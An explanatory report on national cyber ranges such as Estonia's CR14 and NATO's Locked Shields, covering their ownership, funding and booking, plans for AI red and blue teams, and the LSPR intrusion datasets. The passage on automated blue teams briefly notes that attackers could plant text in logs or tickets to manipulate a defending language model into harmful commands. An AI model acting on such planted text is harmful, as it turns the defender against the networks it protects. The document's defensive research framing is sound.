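# National cyber range platforms outside the United States and their use for testing AI intrusion agents

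## What is a cyber range, and what makes one national?

A cyber range is an isolated environment of real or virtual machines and networks where people can attack and defend computer systems without harming anyone outside it. Armed forces, universities and companies use ranges to train staff, test products before release and study attacks that would be illegal on a live network. Estonia, the Czech Republic, Finland, Norway, Sweden, Japan, Singapore and China all have ranges that are arguably national, though the reasons differ by country. More recently, researchers have begun to run AI intrusion agents on ranges. These agents are programs, usually built on a large language model, that plan and carry out a break-in by themselves.

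Definitions differ beyond this rough description. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes ranges as interactive, simulated representations of an organisation's network, systems, tools and applications, connected to a simulated internet. The European Cyber Security Organisation (ECSO), a Brussels association of companies, universities and public bodies, found this too narrow because most uses also involve building the simulated network, monitoring it and keeping score. ECSO's *Understanding Cyber Ranges* (2020) therefore defines a range as a platform for developing, delivering and using such environments. Under this definition, the same range can simulate a bank one week and a power station the next.

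ECSO concedes that, under the wider definition, a powerful laptop with a few virtual machines (software that behaves like separate physical computers) could count as an extreme example of a cyber range. Virág, Čegan and colleagues (2021) write in *Current State of The Art and Future of European Cyber Range Ecosystem* that, because there is no standard for what counts as a range, the term covers both the laptop and the Estonian defence ministry's multi-million-euro facility.

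The term "testbed" overlaps with "cyber range". A testbed is a shared research facility where experimenters set up their own networks, and some testbeds also serve as cyber ranges. Older surveys used other labels too, such as "attack lab", which *A Systematic Review of Cyber Range Taxonomies* (2025) traces to a 2013 inventory of early platforms. *A review of cyber ranges and test beds* (Ukwandu et al., 2020) classified the two kinds of facility separately, but the differences between them were already shrinking.

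### One exercise, from scenario to reset

An exercise begins with a scenario, which defines its machines, networks, weaknesses, goals and story. Some scenarios contain little more than a network to explore, while others add a plot and a timetable of events. *ACTING* (Christou, Michalopoulou and colleagues, 2026) describes a current way of writing scenarios. The ACTING platform, co-funded by the European Defence Fund, coordinates exercises across several independent ranges. A designer places virtual machines, network segments, traffic generators and scoring modules on a visual canvas, and the software turns the drawing into a file that a range can read. The file covers the machines and the logic of the exercise, including "injects", the events that organisers introduce during it.

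The range then builds what the file describes. Orchestration software creates and configures the virtual machines, and a hypervisor, the layer between them and the physical hardware, keeps them from interfering with each other. Someone could set up five machines by hand, but for hundreds or thousands, ECSO regards orchestration as a requirement in practice. Each isolated running copy of the scenario is called a sandbox and is assigned to one team, trainee or agent. Twenty trainees can therefore work on the same scenario at once, and one who breaks a server affects only their own sandbox.

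The red team attacks, the blue team defends, and the white team runs the exercise, enforces its rules and keeps score. In a live-fire exercise, the red team uses real attack tools against running systems, and the blue team has to detect and contain the damage as it happens. Other exercises have only one active side, such as when a trainee attacks a network that nobody is defending.

Colours beyond these three are less settled, so anyone comparing exercises has to check what they stand for. ECSO's *Cyber Range Features Checklist & List of European Providers* (2025) adds a green team for the range's technical support, a purple team for ethical hacking that strengthens defence, and a grey team for coordination and scoring. In ACTING, "grey" is one of the profiles for simulated users.

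Scoring depends on what the range records. In the simplest form, participants type in answers and the system marks them. More elaborate ranges capture network traffic, memory contents and the tools participants used, and automatically check whether the defended services still work. In ACTING, software at each participating range links actions to the trainees who performed them. A central component then combines the individual measures into a score for each part of the exercise and for the whole.

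Finally, operators reset the range by returning the virtual machines to a saved state, or by deleting them and rebuilding the sandbox from the scenario file, so that the next team starts where the previous one did. Virág and colleagues write that security testing needs quick recovery, separation from the internet, separation between scenarios and the ability to run several scenarios in parallel.

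Although a range may be quick to reset, the same paper reports that a good training scenario takes weeks or months to write and that most large defence exercises need one to two years of development and testing. An exercise can also occupy a range for much longer than it lasts. Locked Shields, a NATO-affiliated exercise, lasts two days but occupies its range for more than 30.

### Emulation and simulation

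Cyber ranges differ in how much of the copied network is real. Emulation runs real operating systems and software on physical or virtual machines, so real tools work on them. Simulation models the network in software and represents attacks as abstract moves, without running real tools.

*NASimEmu* (Janisch, Pevný and Lisý, 2023) provides both simulated and emulated versions of networks like that of a small office with ten machines, counting the router that joins its parts and the attacker's own computer. In the simulated version, each machine is only a row of values in a program's memory. The row records the machine's address, operating system and services, whether the attacker has found it, and the attacker's level of access. When the attacker "breaks into" a machine, the program checks whether the right service appears in the row and, if it does, raises the access level, without sending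 any network traffic or exploiting real software.

The emulated version of the same office consists of ten virtual machines on a single consumer-grade computer. An attack is now a command to Metasploit, a widely used toolkit of ready-made attacks, which sends real traffic to a real service on another machine. Attack tools can therefore run only in emulation. A scanner, for instance, opens connections and reads the replies, but a simulated machine is a row of values in memory, which cannot accept a connection or reply.

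Simulation is still used because it is much faster than emulation. Janisch and colleagues could train an attacking program through about 200,000 simulated moves in six minutes on two processor cores, with 256 copies of the environment running at once. In the emulated office, the trained program then recovered the protected file within 17 recorded steps. Connections sometimes failed there, and so did attacks, for no obvious reason. The simulation had included neither kind of failure, but the program handled them by trying again.

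The paper describes this single run as qualitative, and it is weak evidence that training in simulation is enough in general. The simulator also left out stolen passwords, firewalls that block only some traffic, and active defenders.

Other research groups distinguish emulation from simulation in the same way. In *Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2023), the emulated half of the system runs on virtual machines or a real network, and its actions use operational tools. Emulation takes more labour. *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2024) explains that every action in an emulated environment has to work in the network itself, whereas in a simulation a programmer only has to represent it in code. Researchers who start from scratch may spend a year or more building an environment that still isn't realistic enough.

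Official documents use these terms more loosely. ECSO's "simulation environment" usually contains virtual machines with real operating systems, so it counts as emulation in the stricter sense. Most large ranges also mix the two, with emulated servers and simulated employees who browse the web and email each other. The term "attack simulation" can be especially misleading, because ECSO found that in many ranges it means replaying recorded network traffic, with no live attacker for the defenders to face.

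### What "national" can mean

A range can be national in at least four ways, which do not always occur together. The state may own it, as Estonia's defence ministry owned the facility that Virág and colleagues mention. The state may pay for a range owned by someone else, typically a university or research institute. A government may name the range in its cyber or defence strategy, treating it as part of the country's capability regardless of who owns it. Or the range may be open to schools, firms and agencies across the country.

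The last sense can conflict with the first. A state-owned military range may admit almost nobody, while a university may open its range to anyone who asks. Names are also a poor guide to who provides a range. For example, a university, NTNU, provides the Norwegian Cyber Range.

Published sources rarely say which sense of "national" they mean. In a study of European ranges completed in 2020, Jamk, a Finnish university of applied sciences, reported seven "national cyber ranges" in Finland. Their operators were Jamk's own cybersecurity centre, the state research centre VTT, the University of Tampere, Turku University of Applied Sciences, a company called Rugged Tooling and two bodies that asked to stay anonymous. "National" seems to have meant only that the ranges were in Finland.

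The European Union's defence cooperation framework, PESCO, uses "national" differently. PESCO's leaflet *Cyber Ranges Federation (CRF)* (2025) describes an Estonian-led project, set up in November 2021, to join "existing national Cyber Ranges" into one larger cluster. Here a national range is one that a government can bring to a military partnership. The leaflet lists sixteen states and gives 2026 as the completion year. It justifies the project by describing ranges as essential, scarce and unequal in capability. The achievements it reports are modest, mainly an international community, shared knowledge and support for grant applications. A permanent federation of ranges is still among the project's criteria for success.

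### How many there are, and how much is public

Nobody has a reliable count of cyber ranges. The Jamk survey found 39 in Europe, including seven in Finland, four in Sweden, and three each in Germany and Greece. Finland may lead partly because a Finnish institution ran the survey and presumably knew its neighbours best. Two of the seven Finnish operators declined to be named. The survey also found that ordinary office networks, where many real intrusions begin, were under-represented in exercises compared with industrial and other specialised systems, which surprised the researchers.

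ECSO's 2025 list of European providers has 25 entries, 20 listed as commercial products and five as open source. It is a buyer's guide that counts platforms, whereas Jamk counted facilities. One entry is a cloud service for group discussion exercises, which a stricter definition would leave out. Finland's RGCE and the Norwegian Cyber Range are both listed as "commercial off the shelf", although educational institutions run them, and the Czech KYPO platform is listed as open source. The list omits CR14, Estonia's national range, but includes Talgen, an Estonian company whose entry credits it with designing the next-generation platform of the NATO Cyber Range.

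Academic work offers a third view, of how ranges are put together. Ear, Remy and Xu (2023), in *Towards Automated Cyber Range Design*, analysed 45 range architectures from the published literature and reduced them to six types:

- physical equipment throughout;
- virtual machines on a central group of servers;
- a private cloud on the operator's premises;
- a rented public cloud;
- virtual machines spread over users' own computers;
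- a hybrid of these.

For the private cloud, the main tool is OpenStack, open-source software that turns a group of servers into a cloud of virtual machines and networks. Ear and colleagues warn that it brings "immense complexity", with more than 30 component services and at least a dozen servers. The six types are a useful vocabulary, but they acknowledge that the scores they give each type rest on their own judgement. They studied 45 designs, a number that gives little indication of how many ranges exist.

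All such studies can cover only what operators publish. *A Survey of Cyber Range Training Exercise Scenario Description, Generation, and Execution* (Garg, Boualouache and colleagues) started from 590 records and kept 107 publications. It excluded proprietary ranges that lacked technical detail, and it notes that many commercial and military ranges remain opaque. The literature therefore describes university platforms in depth and military ones hardly at all, so the amount of coverage doesn't indicate which ranges are larger or better.

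### Five facts about any range

Because the evidence is uneven, comparing ranges requires five facts about each: who owns it, what it runs on, how its operators build and reset scenarios, what it records, and who may use it.

Ownership determines who can approve an outsider's access, and often which secrecy rules apply. The underlying platform matters because, as Virág and colleagues observe, content is always tied to a specific platform, so two organisations that want to share scenarios generally have to run the same software. The method of building and resetting the range determines how many times an operator can repeat a test from an identical starting point, which is essential for measurement but not for training.

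Ear and colleagues point out that the sensors a range uses to monitor itself leave foreign traces in the network, which can spoil an experiment's control group. An operator testing an AI agent therefore has to weigh the value of a full record against the chance that recording changes what the agent sees.

ECSO lists possible users of cyber ranges, from military units and security professionals to students and event organisers, but cautions that not every range is open to all of them. Some ranges can be used only on site, while others can be reached remotely through a gateway. A range that allows remote access may still be open only to users from its own country or alliance.

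## What does Estonia's CR14 consist of, and who controls it?

CR14, short for Cyber Range 14, is a state foundation in Tallinn that runs cyber ranges for the Estonian government, NATO and private companies. The Estonian Ministry of Defence controls it, but other governments and the European Union fund much of its work, and the conditions attached to their money and equipment affect who may use which range.

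### From a Defence Forces range to a state foundation

In 2007, denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service with traffic until it stops responding, took down Estonian banks, government email and broadcasters. Hall (2019), in *Cyber Estonia*, an article for the US military's European Command, traces the country's investment in cyber defence to those attacks and dates its cyber range to 2011. The Estonian Defence Forces operated the range. According to CR14's website, the same infrastructure became the basis of a NATO Cyber Range after NATO's 2014 summit in Wales.

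The ministry took a more direct role on 8 April 2019, when it opened a Cyber Security Exercises and Training Centre, already called CR14, in the former premises of a Tallinn IT college. The Estonian Ministry of Defence (2019) announced that the centre would operate under the ministry and that training equipment belonging to the Defence Forces would move in "in the near future". By then, more than 5,000 people from over 30 countries had taken part in exercises on the Estonian and NATO range, which the ministry still described as one system. The handover seems to have been gradual, as Hall still named the Defence Forces as the operator five weeks after the opening.

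CR14 took its present legal form, a state foundation, at the end of 2020. The Government of Estonia's order of 12 November, *Volitus Sihtasutuse CR14 asutamiseks ja nõusolek riigivara üleandmiseks* (2020), authorised the defence minister to found it. Its purposes are research and development in defence and dual-use (civilian and military) cybersecurity, international cooperation, training, and services and advice. An Estonian foundation has no members or shareholders. It manages assets for the purposes in its statutes, and whoever exercises the founder's rights has final authority. The cabinet gave those rights to the Ministry of Defence.

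Regia's *Sihtasutus CR14*, a compilation of Estonian public registers, lists the foundation's registration date as 7 December 2020, while CR14 dates its founding to 1 January 2021, presumably the day it began work.

The cabinet also let the minister transfer movable state property to the foundation as a founding contribution. Regia lists no real estate in CR14's name, so the foundation apparently owns equipment but not the building it works in. CR14 had 79 employees in the third quarter of 2026. Its only management board member, Carl-Robert Reidolf, took the post on 3 August 2026.

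### Four ranges and a fifth for space

CR14 lists four ranges, which differ mainly in whom they serve.

The Estonian Cyber Range is for national and bilateral defence training. It hosts the live-fire exercise Locked Shields and Crossed Swords, an exercise for attackers. CR14 and the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a NATO-accredited research and training institute in Tallinn, also use it for research and development.

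NATO holds its own large events on the NATO Cyber Range, including Cyber Coalition and the Coalition Warrior Interoperability eXercise, in which allies check that their military systems work together.

The Classified Cyber Range is for work that cannot take place on an unclassified network. CR14 describes it in one sentence, without technical detail. *Vara arvele võtmine* (2024), an Estonian Ministry of Defence order about bookkeeping, states that the range's hardware and software came through an agreement that Estonia's defence procurement agency concluded with a US government agency on 4 September 2019. In April 2024 the ministry approved the entry of these assets on CR14's own books, backdated to the end of 2023. The agreement's reference, EN-B-UDK, has the form of a case number in the Foreign Military Sales programme, through which the US government sells defence equipment to other governments.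 If it is one, the programme's standard terms would require American consent before Estonia passed the equipment to anyone else, so CR14 could not decide alone to lend this range to a foreign laboratory.

The fourth is the Open Cyber Range. Unlike other nationally developed ranges, it is also meant for private companies, according to the Estonian Ministry of Defence's *Open Cyber Range*. The ministry and CR14 built it with Tallinn University of Technology (TalTech) and the Norwegian university NTNU. Customers can use it to run exercises, test products or build digital twins, which are working virtual copies of physical systems such as power plants.

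CR14 has since added a Space Cyber Range for testing satellites and related equipment, in partnership with the European Space Agency. Its development partners are Spaceit, CybExer, CGI and the University of Tartu.

Little is public about the machines behind the military ranges. Besides Talgen, the known suppliers of the NATO range include Guardtime, a blockchain company. IBTimes UK's *Blockchain innovator Guardtime wins contract for next-generation Nato cyber range* names it as the designer and builder of a new version. Shephard Media's *Estonia to develop command platform for NATO Cyber Range* reports a further contract for an automated command platform for preparing and running exercises. The contracts don't show which hypervisor the ranges use, how many servers they have or how quickly an operator can reset a scenario.

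In *Foundation CR14*, a promotional profile on b2match for a 2025 trade fair, CR14 says it has supported exercises with more than 6,000 participants, 6,000 virtualised systems and 8,000 attacks, and has generated more than 67 terabytes of network traffic in a single exercise. It does not name the exercises, and the figures may come from different ones. If they are right, the infrastructure is large, but they do not establish that it can run the same test many times from an identical start.

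The Open Cyber Range is the exception, with public source code and documentation. Users describe scenarios in a scenario definition language, a text format that the software turns into machines and networks. A researcher can therefore inspect how the range builds a scenario before deciding whether to use it.

### What NATO Secret accreditation means

In *NATO practises collective cyber defence during Cyber Coalition 2025*, a report for the defence publisher Janes, Fiorenza calls CR14 the only NATO-accredited cyber centre, to the level of NATO Secret. Security accreditation is an authority's formal approval for a system to handle classified information up to a stated level. Secret is the second highest of NATO's four levels, below Cosmic Top Secret.

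In principle, CR14 may host exercises that contain real NATO Secret material, such as plans, network details or intelligence about an adversary's methods. This approval does not extend to Cosmic Top Secret material. Under the general rules for such systems, people who work with classified material need a security clearance and a reason to see it, and connections to less protected networks need separate approval. The specific conditions for CR14 are not public, and neither is the list of rooms, networks or ranges that the accreditation covers. It probably does not cover the Open Cyber Range, given that range's intended users.

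The accreditation is more of an obstacle than an advantage for testing AI. A hosted model runs on its developer's servers, so an agent built on one would have to send what it found in the range to those servers. An open-weight model could run inside the range, but the testers would still need clearances and might be unable to publish their findings.

### Who pays

Hall put spending on range capabilities in Estonia at more than 10 million euros by May 2019. The Estonian government provided some of the money, and NATO members and partner countries provided the rest through memorandums of understanding, written agreements that set out each country's contribution. Hall does not divide the total between Estonia and the others. The allies' contributions help explain why a country of about 1.3 million people hosts the alliance's range.

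Norway paid for the Open Cyber Range through the state agency Innovation Norway. The Estonian Ministry of Defence's *Open Cyber Range (OCR)* gives a planned budget of up to 3,331,765 euros over 36 months, all from the grant. EEA Grants' *Open Cyber Range (OCR)* lists the final cost as 2,530,363 euros, about a quarter less.

The CR14 foundation's total assets rose from 6.0 million euros in 2021 to 9.7 million in 2023 and 46.9 million in 2025, according to Regia. Most of the increase was offset by short-term liabilities, which rose to 36.5 million euros over the same period. Net assets were 10.4 million euros in 2025, up from 7.7 million in 2023. Equipment and other long-term assets hardly changed, at 5.8 million euros.

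The most likely explanation is that CR14 holds advance payments for projects it coordinates and must pass part of them on to partners. The European project described below began in November 2025, so it could account for some of the latest increase, but not for the 16.5 million euros of liabilities at the end of 2024.

### Who uses it

Cyber Coalition is the best documented recent use of CR14. The 2025 exercise ran from 28 November to 4 December, and Fiorenza counts over 1,300 participants from 29 NATO countries and seven partners: Austria, Georgia, Ireland, Japan, South Korea, Switzerland and Ukraine. Greece, Luxembourg and Montenegro were the only allies that did not take part. Armenia sent observers, which made it eligible to take part in 2026. NATO's Military Committee governs the exercise, and Allied Command Transformation, the NATO command responsible for developing the alliance's forces,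 leads it.

Only about 200 people came to Tallinn for the exercise. The rest worked from military headquarters and other sites around the world, on virtual systems that CR14 hosted, according to The Record's *Amid rising threats, NATO holds its largest-ever cyberdefense exercise*. A national team might begin with delayed satellite data or odd entries in a fuel depot's logs. It then had to share intelligence with other countries to establish whether the cause was an accident, a crime or a hostile state. The organisers wrote seven storylines, all below the threshold at which NATO's collective defence clause applies, and included a space scenario for the first time. Lawyers and logistics planners took part alongside malware analysts.

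The exercise director, Commander Brian Caplan of the US Navy, stressed that nobody wins Cyber Coalition, since its purpose is cooperation. It would be a poor test of an AI intrusion agent, because much of the difficulty lies in deciding whom to tell and when, and it has no score for comparing attackers. The exercise does show that CR14 can serve more than a thousand remote users at once, including some from countries outside both NATO and the EU.

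A smaller event came closer to a contest between attackers and defenders. From 17 to 21 May 2026, soldiers from the US Army's Multi-Domain Command – Europe and the Maryland Army National Guard's 169th Cyber Protection Team defended simulated power and rail networks at CR14. The U.S. Department of War's *Sword 26*, named after the US Army exercise series that included the training, describes a red team of Estonian Defence Forces members attacking from several places in the city. The blue team searched the network for suspicious activity and tried to close weaknesses before the attackers reached them. The department reported no scores or outcomes.

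Other outsiders have come through their governments or European bodies. The British Ministry of Defence held a competition at CR14 in 2023, covered in The Record's *UK military intelligence team wins Western Europe's largest cyber warfare exercise*. Later that year CybExer (2023), an Estonian company that sells cyber range software, announced that it would run the European Defence Agency's annual exercise for military computer emergency teams with CR14. The previous edition drew over 200 experts from the agency's member states and Switzerland.

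### CITADEL Range and its planned AI teams

CR14 also coordinates CITADEL Range, a European project to develop new tools for military cyber ranges. Defense News' *European Defence Fund funnels money to drones, hypersonic defense, AI* (2025) reported that the European Defence Fund, the EU's programme for joint defence research and development, awarded the project 48 million euros. According to CybExer (2026), the total budget is 60.4 million euros and the consortium has 39 organisations from 18 EU states. Defence ministries are paying part of the remainder.

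The other partners' figures vary slightly. KIOS CoE, a research centre at the University of Cyprus, gives both 36 and 39 partners on the same page, and 19 states. The Royal Military Academy in Belgium dates the project from 1 November 2025 to 30 April 2029, matching the stated length of 42 months. Airbus, Leonardo, Thales and Rheinmetall are members, as are two universities that run their own ranges. One is Jamk in Finland. The other is Masaryk University, the Czech university behind KYPO, according to its *CITADEL Range*.

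The project's partners are to deliver seven tools or frameworks that plug into states' existing ranges, linked by a common protocol. Despite its name, the project will not produce a cyber range itself. The tools cover areas including cross-border classified exercises, digital twins, and the accreditation of ranges and trainees. The aim fits PESCO's Estonian-led federation of national ranges, which is also meant to support joint development of cyber technology.

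CybExer leads the work on AI, which has six parts: a framework for using AI in exercises, content creation, a red team, a blue team, a moderator, and analytics and reporting. The company argues that scenarios written by hand are slow and costly to build and become predictable once a team has seen them, and that AI will allow harder and more frequent training without a matching increase in effort. This is a vendor's forecast, made when the project was less than a year old and not backed by published results. CybExer's chief operating officer, Aare Reintam, says the exercises will let forces test "AI-enabled capabilities" before they depend on them. That would bring CITADEL close to AI evaluation, although its stated purpose is to train people.

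The term "AI red team" may also describe something less autonomous than it suggests. In its 2024 call for proposals, the European Defence Fund asked for red and blue teams with "hybrid skills (human + AI)", and elsewhere for human teams equipped with AI-based tools. CybExer does not specify whether it is building an assistant for a soldier, an AI intrusion agent that works alone, or something in between.

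The call also requires fairly little evidence that the prototypes work. Applicants had to test every prototype, but they had to put only "one or more" through live-fire demonstrations with at least three countries. One demonstration had to be newly organised and another had to be part of an existing exercise series. Validation of the AI components was optional. The consortium may well do more, but it could meet the terms of the call without publishing a measurement of how well its AI attacker performs.

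The Fund, whose legal basis is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/697* (2021), is meant to strengthen Europe's own defence industry. The call lists reduced dependence on non-European suppliers among the expected effects. The strictest restriction on the results concerns ownership. In an answer published as the European Parliament's *Mechanism to control exports of products* (2021), the European Commission said it will demand its money back if a recipient transfers ownership of results to a third country, or a body from one, against the security and defence interests of the Union and its members. Third countries are those neither in the EU nor associated with the Fund. They include the United States, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, but not Norway, which is associated.

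The Commission's answer covers transfers of ownership, not use, so it does not rule out an American or British team attacking a range that contains CITADEL tools with the range owner's consent. The team would probably also need consent from the partner that holds the rights to the tool, and national export controls on military technology would apply.

### Booking a range

Outside customers can book the Open Cyber Range in two ways, according to the ministry. They can agree their needs and goals with CR14's staff, who then help to run the exercise on the range's hardware. Since June 2024, when the full platform was due to be ready, they should also be able to design the whole exercise alone, through a user interface and the scenario definition language. The ministry intends the range for small and medium-sized Estonian firms, particularly those with legal duties under the country's Cybersecurity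 Act, and for start-ups that want to validate a product. CR14 also planned to make the range a test site for DIANA, NATO's accelerator for defence start-ups.

CR14's prices are not published, and the ministry promises "cost-effective" training without giving a figure. Regia lists CR14's taxable turnover as 3.84 million euros in the first quarter of 2026 and 55,802 euros in the second. This suggests that customer income is irregular and comes from a few large invoices rather than steady sales at fixed prices, although the figures may not include grants. Anyone who wants to test an AI agent there would probably have to negotiate a price.

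CR14 has no public terms for AI agents. It says it serves public and private clients in Estonia and abroad, and *CR14 Foundation Estonia*, an EU skills profile by Misheva updated in June 2026, lists testing, validation and experimentation among CR14's services. A foreign research group could therefore reasonably ask to test an agent there. The group would have to agree with CR14 on whether the agent may reach a hosted model over the internet, who keeps the logs, and whether the group may publish them.

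The Estonian and NATO ranges have no public booking process. The outside users on record came through a ministry, an armed force, NATO or an EU agency, so a foreign government has a much better chance of access than a university or an AI company acting alone. Even a government would probably need Estonian approval to use the Classified Cyber Range, and American approval too if the equipment did come through Foreign Military Sales.

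The cheapest option is for a laboratory to run the Open Cyber Range software on its own servers instead of booking. The software is free to download and use, and its developers designed it to work with other open-source tools. The laboratory would not need CR14's permission, but it would not get CR14's staff or the scenarios they have built up over more than a decade of exercises.

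## What does Locked Shields run on, and how do AI researchers get in?

CR14 hosts Locked Shields, but CCDCOE, the NATO-accredited institute in Tallinn, has organised it since 2010. A research group that wants to take part therefore has to ask CCDCOE.

The first Locked Shields exercise had 60 participants from four nations, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Locked Shields 2026*, an article for the trade publication SecurityWeek. The April 2026 exercise had more than 4,000 participants from 41 nations. They were divided into 16 blue teams that faced about 8,000 attacks over two days, according to CCDCOE's *World's largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026).

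### Two days in Berylia

Each blue team plays a rapid-reaction unit sent to help Berylia, a fictional country under attack from the fictional Crimsonia. The teams are multinational and mostly take part from their home countries. In 2026, Latvia teamed up with Singapore, and Ukraine with Romania and Moldova (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine takes part in Locked Shields 2026 NATO cyber exercise*). A NATO team joined Norway and Iceland at the Norwegian Cyber Command in Lillehammer, according to *NATO teams up with Norway and Iceland* (2026), a notice from NCIA, NATO's communications agency.

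Each team in Locked Shields takes charge of a network of more than 140 physical and virtual hosts (Dijk, Melella and colleagues, 2025, *Next Steps in Cyber Blue Team Automation*). Some are ordinary office systems, others are industrial controllers or 5G equipment, and in 2026 the organisers added an election system. Every team gets an identical copy of the network, isolated from the others. The team hardens its systems before the attacks begin, then watches for intrusions and responds to them, reports what it has seen, and restores whatever the attackers have broken.

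One central red team attacks all the blue teams. It plans its operations in advance but can change tactics as the defenders react, according to Leoste's (2025) TalTech master's thesis, *Comparative Analysis of Deep Learning and Machine Learning for Network Intrusion Detection*. Another group plays Berylia's computer users, and the red team can trick them into opening an infected file, so a blue team that patches every server may still lose one.

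*Evaluating Blue Team TTPs Against Cyber Threats* (Tammsoo, 2026), another TalTech thesis, describes the scoring. Bots check the defended services at regular intervals and deduct points when one stops responding. Teams also lose points for each successful attack. They earn points by solving forensic puzzles and writing good incident reports, and the exercise also tests their legal and media work.

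Under these rules, a team that disconnects a server to stop an attack loses points for the outage, and an automated defender that blocks too much would lose points in the same way. The final score also combines so many kinds of work that it is hard to tell how much any one tool contributed.

### CR14's machines and Amazon's

Locked Shields 2025 had 8,000 virtual systems on a range operated by CR14, according to *41 Countries Taking Part in NATO's Locked Shields 2025 Cyber Defense Exercise* (Kovacs, 2025). The 17 blue teams had some 140 hosts each, which accounts for only about 2,400 of the systems. The rest presumably include the attackers' machines, the simulated internet and the simulated users.

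AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, says it hosted more than half of the virtual machines in the 2026 exercise, the third in a row it has worked on. If that is right, CR14 hosted less than half. AWS also set up more than 50 cloud accounts for the teams, each with several applications to defend. Kovacs's account of the 2025 exercise is probably too simple, since AWS was already involved that year.

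AWS has an interest in a large figure, and CCDCOE has not published its own breakdown. CCDCOE lists CR14, AWS and Microsoft among more than 100 industry partners but does not say who hosts what. CR14 may also look after equipment that cannot move to a cloud, such as physical industrial controllers, though no public account confirms this.

The cloud has also changed the exercise's tactics. In 2026 the red team used more than 100 deployments of CloudFront, Amazon's web content delivery service, to hide the traffic between its own servers and the machines it had compromised. Blocking an attacker's address is less effective in the cloud, because attackers can rebuild their infrastructure at new addresses within minutes.

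A laboratory could rent the cloud services that Locked Shields uses, but it would not have the scenario, which CCDCOE and its partners rebuild each year and do not publish as a package that others can run.

### The Partners' Run

The main exercise is for national teams. Companies, universities and defence organisations can take part in the Partners' Run, a full rehearsal some weeks earlier where CCDCOE tests the new environment. The 2026 rehearsal, on 25 and 26 March, had 16 teams and roughly 6,000 attacks. *Warm-up for NATO CCDCOE Cyber Defence Exercise* (2026), from USTP, an Austrian university that took part, lists Siemens, Ericsson, the Polish Naval Academy, Adelaide University and a joint team of Hungarian universities among the other participants. Adelaide's presence suggests that CCDCOE accepts institutions from well outside Europe.

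Taking part requires a lot of people. The winning joint team from the University of Tartu and the Estonian Defence League prepared more than 120 participants from over 20 companies and public bodies, and its leaders began preparing in December (University of Tartu, 2026). The exercise director, Dan Ungureanu, says a successful institution has to perform well in technology, law, strategic decision-making and communication. A small AI laboratory would struggle to do all this without partners.

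AI researchers have entered this way as their own blue team, the Joint AI Research Team, which combines armasuisse (the Swiss defence procurement office), the Netherlands Defence Academy and CCDCOE. Their entry shows that CCDCOE is willing to let experimental AI defend a network during a live-fire exercise. But because CCDCOE organises the exercise and belongs to the team, it is poor evidence of how easily outside researchers could get in.

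In March 2026, Mauno Pihelgas, a member of the team, described its work on the community site of the software company Dynatrace. The team explored how agents could sort large volumes of alerts, add context to them and pick out the incidents most likely to take a service down. In one experiment, agents separately found the same vulnerability on several hosts, at slightly different stages of the attack. Pihelgas concludes that sharing what they knew could have sped up detection considerably. He gives no score or ranking for the team, so his account is better evidence of what the agents attempted than of how well they defended.

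National teams also bring AI into the main exercise. According to Tammsoo's interviews, at least one blue team used it in 2024 to answer support tickets. Alias Robotics, a security company, says its language model supported more than 60 analysts at once in 2026 and processed 3.5 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. The token count is the vendor's own figure and measures usage, which may have little to do with how much the model helped the analysts.

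### How an automated blue team would work

The Joint AI Research Team is working towards a blue team that needs no people. Roland Meier of armasuisse and colleagues published a design for one in 2021, before the first chatbots based on large language models became popular, and Dijk and colleagues revisited it in 2025. The design has five parts:

- sensors, which collect network traffic, event logs, device credentials and users' support tickets;
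- a situation database, which stores everything the sensors collect;
- an AI engine, which analyses the stored data and adds its findings to the database;
- control logic, which decides from the contents of the database when to act;
- actuators, which carry out the action, for example by logging in to a machine remotely, changing a firewall rule, rebooting a device or answering a ticket.

When an unauthorised process starts on an important server, a sensor records the event in the database and the AI engine marks it as suspicious. The control logic then triggers a response. In the updated design, a language model can write the script that ends the process and quarantines its files, and an actuator runs the script on the server.

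Language models extend the AI engine's input and output, since they can read messy text from the sensors and write commands for the actuators. Dijk and colleagues would start with four uses: turning support tickets into technical instructions, writing reports, finding and fixing misconfigurations, and combining evidence from several sources. The first two are largely office work, but they make sense here because the exercise rewards good reports and tickets arrive during the attacks.

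The same change creates new weaknesses. A model may invent a fact, and a fully automated team would have no person to notice. Dijk and colleagues also warn that an attacker could manipulate a model into issuing harmful commands. This is plausible in Locked Shields, where attackers can influence some of the text in the logs and perhaps in the tickets.

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so other software has to filter the logs first. Leoste notes that blue teams work on modest virtual machines through a slow encrypted connection, which favours small tools. Some of the log-analysis methods that Dijk and colleagues review send data to a hosted model such as ChatGPT. Another, designed for security logs, uses local models to keep sensitive records on the premises.

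Measurement may be the hardest problem, because Locked Shields happens only once a year. Dijk and colleagues want a permanent test environment, possibly on a cyber range, that can repeat an attack many times without a human red team. They don't report having built one. According to the description of a conference talk by Meier, early-stage prototypes are running in a range, but fully autonomous defence is still a goal.

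### What the LSPR datasets record

Researchers who cannot join the exercise can download recordings of it. LSPR23 and LSPR24 come from the 2023 and 2024 Partners' Runs. LSPR23 contains traffic captured on the network of a virtual blue team that was added to collect the data.

LSPR23 contains about 16 million flows, each summarising one exchange of packets between two endpoints. The researchers labelled a flow malicious if either endpoint belonged to the red team's known infrastructure, and benign otherwise; 1.6 million were labelled malicious. They also added a log of service outages, a list of the red team's documented attacks, and alerts from Suricata, an open-source intrusion detector.

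This rule is simple and mostly reliable, but it fails when an attacker takes over a blue team machine and uses it to attack another. Both endpoints then belong to the blue team, so the rule labels the flow benign. A detector trained on these labels may learn to ignore an attacker's movement through a network after a break-in. The benign traffic is also unusual because part of it comes from the scoring bots.

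LSPR24 is larger, with 20 million flows and about 13,000 network addresses, 372 of them linked to the red team. Dijk and colleagues drew it from over 400 GB of traffic and more than 6 million log entries, collected over 31.6 hours. They say they corrected the labelling of attacks launched from compromised machines, and they added detection signatures for Cobalt Strike, a commercial attack toolkit. The download, *Locked Shields Partners Run 24 (LSPR24)* (2025), is 8 GB, so it evidently contains processed records and not the full capture.

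Detectors do very well on a single year's data. *LSPR23* (Melella, 2024), the paper that introduced the first dataset, reports an F1 score of 0.997 for an existing classifier. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of alarms that are correct and recall R is the share of attacks caught. On the same data, Suricata reached only 53.1% with its standard rules.

To test whether such results last, Leoste trained a neural network and a random forest (which combines the votes of many decision trees) on the 2023 data. He then applied both to the 2024 data without retraining.

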